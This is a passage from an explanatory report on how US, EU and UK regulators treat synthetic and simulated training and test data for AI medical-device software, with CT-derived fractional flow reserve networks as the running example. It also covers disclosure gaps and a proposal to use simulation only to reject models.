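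The FDA's draft defines synthetic data as data "created artificially", for instance by statistical modelling or computer simulation. A maker who uses such data for training or testing should explain "how the data were generated and why they are fit-for-purpose". The FDA sets no minimum share of real cases and names no test for deciding whether synthetic data are fit for purpose. For the cFFR network, a good explanation of how the data were generated would describe the settings of the tree generator and the simulator that computed the labels. A coverage table would explain much of why the data are fit for purpose.

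The advice is that test cases should generally come from hospitals that contributed nothing to development, and that the maker should keep those cases from the developers. One hospital is generally not enough, but three or more in different parts of the United States may be. A maker with foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with American ones. This would apply to the TARGET trial, whose results come from six Chinese hospitals.

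The FDA also wants results by subgroup, including disease severity and subtype, because a good overall score can hide a poor score in one subgroup. But unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study needs only "reasonable numbers of patients" from it, not enough to prove anything about it. If a study includes five people with an aneurysm and the model correctly identifies all five, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%, by the calculation for rare diseases.

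The draft warns that a model may learn to recognise the scanner if every diseased patient in its training set was scanned on the same machine. This warning is especially relevant to synthetic data. If a developer fills a gap in the data by adding simulated coarctations to real scans of healthy people, the network can separate the two groups by learning how simulated images look. It would then score very well on a test set built the same way. The simplest precaution is to simulate healthy cases too, in the same style, and to test on real patients with the disease.

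The FDA also addresses refused scans. It gives the example of two skin-disease programs that use the same diagnostic model, one of which looks more accurate only because it rejects more photographs as poor. The agency suggests reporting how many cases the software rejects and recalculating the result as if it had failed on all of them. In the Italian study of CorEx, this recalculation lowers the result from 93% to 64%.

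The FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring a device's performance after 510(k) clearance unless the special controls for that kind of device do. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first made final in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes how makers can agree on future changes with the agency in advance. A maker could use such a plan to retrain a network on more narrowings of the kind it already handles. Offering the network for a disease that the intended use excluded would normally require a new submission.

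### The simulator, and the FDA's own research

In November 2023, the FDA finalized separate guidance on the credibility of computational models in device submissions. It applies to models built from physics or other first principles and excludes stand-alone machine learning. For a blood-flow surrogate, it therefore covers the simulator that produced the training labels, while the 2025 draft guidance covers the network.

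The 2023 guidance starts from the ASME standard V&V 40 but accepts a wider range of evidence. Besides bench tests and comparisons with individual patients, a maker can submit a population-based validation, which compares the spread of a model's results with the spread measured in a group of patients, without matching individuals. This is a sensible check on a generator of virtual patients but a poor one on a diagnostic program, which has to be right about each patient. In the first hospital study of cFFR, the software's average matched the measured average, yet the software missed more than a third of the significant narrowings.

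The evidence for the simulator also has to cover every kind of vessel in the training set, so a validation on mild narrowings would not support its labels for aneurysms.

The FDA runs a research programme on the "possibilities and limitations" of supplementing patient data with synthetic data, which produced M-SYNTH. Researchers on other projects in the programme simulate CT scans of children to assess software that detects bleeding inside the skull, use generative models to make neural networks more robust, and look for ways to judge synthetic data beyond its resemblance to real data. The programme supplies tools but does not change what a manufacturer must prove, so a company that uses one of its data sets still has to justify that choice for its own device.

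### The European Union's device rules

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices, must approve it before sale. Article 61 requires the maker to carry out a clinical evaluation based on clinical data that provide "sufficient clinical evidence" for the intended purpose. Clinical data are information from the use of a device in people, so data from simulated patients don't count.

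As an exception, Article 61 lets a maker rely on bench tests and other non-clinical methods if clinical data are not appropriate for the device, but the maker must justify this from the device's risks, its interaction with the body and the claims made for it. The maker of a CT-FFR program would have difficulty doing so, because the main claim for the program is that it agrees with a measurement in patients.

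2020 guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group divides the evaluation of software into three parts. The maker shows that the quantity the software computes matters medically, that the software computes it correctly from its inputs, and that the result is useful in the intended patients. For cFFR, the near-perfect match with the simulator is evidence for the second part. Only comparisons with pressure-wire measurements and studies of patient outcomes can provide evidence for the third.

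### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's approval. Under Article 10, training, validation and test sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The maker must also examine where the data came from and identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings" and ways to address them.

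A maker that sells a model for aneurysms but trained it on none would struggle to call its training data representative. Article 10 doesn't say how to fix this, and adding simulated aneurysms might be enough. It also doesn't settle whether a simulator's labels count as free of errors, since they are exact only for the simulated artery. The article does mention synthetic data in its rule on detecting bias, which lets makers process sensitive personal data for that purpose only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be sufficient.

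As passed in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) explains two later European Commission proposals that would change this. The first, from 19 November 2025, would delay the requirements for products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The second, from 16 December 2025, is part of a wider revision of the device rules and, according to Medical Device Network, would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk scope. Article 10 would then no longer bind their makers directly. A maker planning a 2027 launch needs to check the Act as amended, because the date in the 2024 text may no longer apply.

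The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would allow more reliance on non-clinical data, including "new approach methodologies" such as in silico testing, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro*. The proposal would also count non-peer-reviewed studies in the scientific literature as clinical data.

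How much this would change is open to dispute. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* notes that manufacturers can already submit computer modelling, laboratory tests and simulated use, and suggests that the new categories may only relabel this evidence. For a CT-FFR program, the practical question is whether notified bodies would accept simulation instead of a comparison with pressure-wire measurements, and a longer list of admissible evidence doesn't settle that.

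### The United Kingdom and the international principles

Great Britain regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. Makers must carry out a clinical evaluation here too, and no provision deals with synthetic training data. Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under the EU's rules, so British hospitals will often see the evidence that a maker assembled for a notified body. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to collect and review data on their devices after sale.

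The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has produced synthetic data itself. Its research data service, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, offers synthetic records modelled on those of family doctors' patients, including a set on cardiovascular disease. Part of the aim was to let regulators and developers test health software without exposing real records. The records are tables of diagnoses, measurements and prescriptions, so they cannot be used to test a model that takes the shape of an artery as input.

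The MHRA's AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, lets selected companies work through a regulatory problem with the agency before their products enter the normal process. Its pilot included the question of how to monitor a model after release. Admission to the Airlock is not approval, and the agency's findings become binding only if they are later written into regulations. MHRA and FDA officials also discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A surrogate model that outputs a fractional flow reserve (FFR) value is not a generative product, even if a generative model produced its training cases.

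In January 2025 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from many countries, published ten principles of good machine-learning practice, building on a list that the US, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, test under clinically relevant conditions, give users clear information and monitor the model in use. Another principle is to focus on how well the doctor and the software perform together. This matters for tools such as CorEx, which was far less accurate without a radiologist's check.

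The principles are advisory. A simulated test set meets the wording of the principle on independence if it shares no cases with the training set, even though the same generator may have produced both sets and left the same gaps in each. A model developed on data that omit a disease would fail the principle on representative data.

### Omitted diseases and disclosure

None of the binding rules above requires a maker to identify which diseases its training data left out and test the model on them. A maker must test the model for its intended use, but can usually do so with a sample in which a rare disease appears once or never. A reviewer at the FDA or a notified body may ask for more, but a hospital can't rely on that.

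The rules on disclosure leave a similar gap. The regulator sees much more than the buyer:

| Source of the duty | What the maker shows the regulator or notified body | What a hospital can read |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations (binding) | Evidence required for the type of device | Directions for use and, for most devices, a public summary |
| FDA draft of 2025 (advice) | Origin of all data, and how any synthetic data were made | Source and size of the training data, and known limitations |
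| EU device rules (binding) | Technical file with the clinical evaluation | Instructions for use; a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III |
| EU AI Act (binding once it applies) | Origin, scope and main characteristics of the training data | Information about the training data "when appropriate" |
| UK device rules (binding) | Technical file with the clinical evaluation | Instructions for use |

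Only the AI Act comes close to legally requiring makers to tell hospitals that a model was trained on simulated patients, and its phrase "when appropriate" leaves room for argument. In the US, a maker can replace the public 510(k) summary with a statement that it will supply the information on request. In either case, it may withhold trade secrets, which could include details of the data generator.

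The FDA suggests that labels disclose limitations such as a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A training set with no such patients is an even stronger reason for disclosure. The agency also cautions that telling users about a serious risk "alone may not be an adequate risk control". A warning in the manual that the software was "not trained on aneurysms" does little for a patient with an undetected aneurysm, because the software will still return a number.

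### Should regulators accept more simulated evidence?

Supporters of simulated evidence can point to two good precedents. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for programs that control insulin pumps. In 2018, FDA researchers published VICTRE, a simulated trial in which 2,986 virtual women had both ordinary and three-dimensional mammograms. The three-dimensional images performed better, as they had in a trial with real women and radiologists. Simulation is also the only affordable source of evidence for some very rare diseases.

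Neither precedent goes as far as approving a CT-FFR model on simulations would. The diabetes simulator replaced animal testing, and trials in people still followed. VICTRE compared two imaging methods in the same virtual women, so a flaw in the simulated breasts affected both methods and partly cancelled out. An FFR estimate has to be right for an individual patient, and no such comparison cancels its errors. About two thirds of the error budget for CT-FFR came from sources other than the network and the tracing, including the assumed response to the drug. Testing against a second simulator with the same assumptions would not detect that part of the error, because the second simulator would reproduce it.

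The argument for stricter rules is strongest for diseases missing from the training data, because the model gives no sign of failure, the hospital often can't see the training data, and only the maker could test for the problem cheaply. Makers reply that regulators already ask for too much. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two major trade associations found the FDA's draft at least partly redundant with its existing guidance. Requiring companies to study every rare disease in patients would also risk making them withdraw, or exclude so many people that the software would hardly be worth buying.

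The plan to take medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk scope comes from the same worry about duplication, since makers would otherwise have to follow two sets of rules for one product. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but for blood-flow software, Article 10 is the only one of the binding texts above that deals directly with training data. If it no longer applied and nothing replaced it, only guidance would cover that data.

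Much of this disagreement disappears if regulators use simulated tests to reject models but not to approve them. A regulator could require a maker to list the diseases within the intended use that were missing from its training data, then run the network and its simulator on artificial cases of each. The simulator behind cFFR takes 196 seconds per patient, so 1,000 such cases would take about 54 hours on one workstation. If the network disagreed badly with its simulator on aneurysms, the maker could not sell it for that use. Even if the two agreed, the maker would still have to test the network on patients before claiming that it works.

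The objection to this proposal is that a simplified simulator may not be valid for the omitted disease either. The maker would then have to pay for three-dimensional simulations or state in the intended use that the disease is excluded. That is a reasonable requirement for a maker who wants to sell to everyone with a CT scan.
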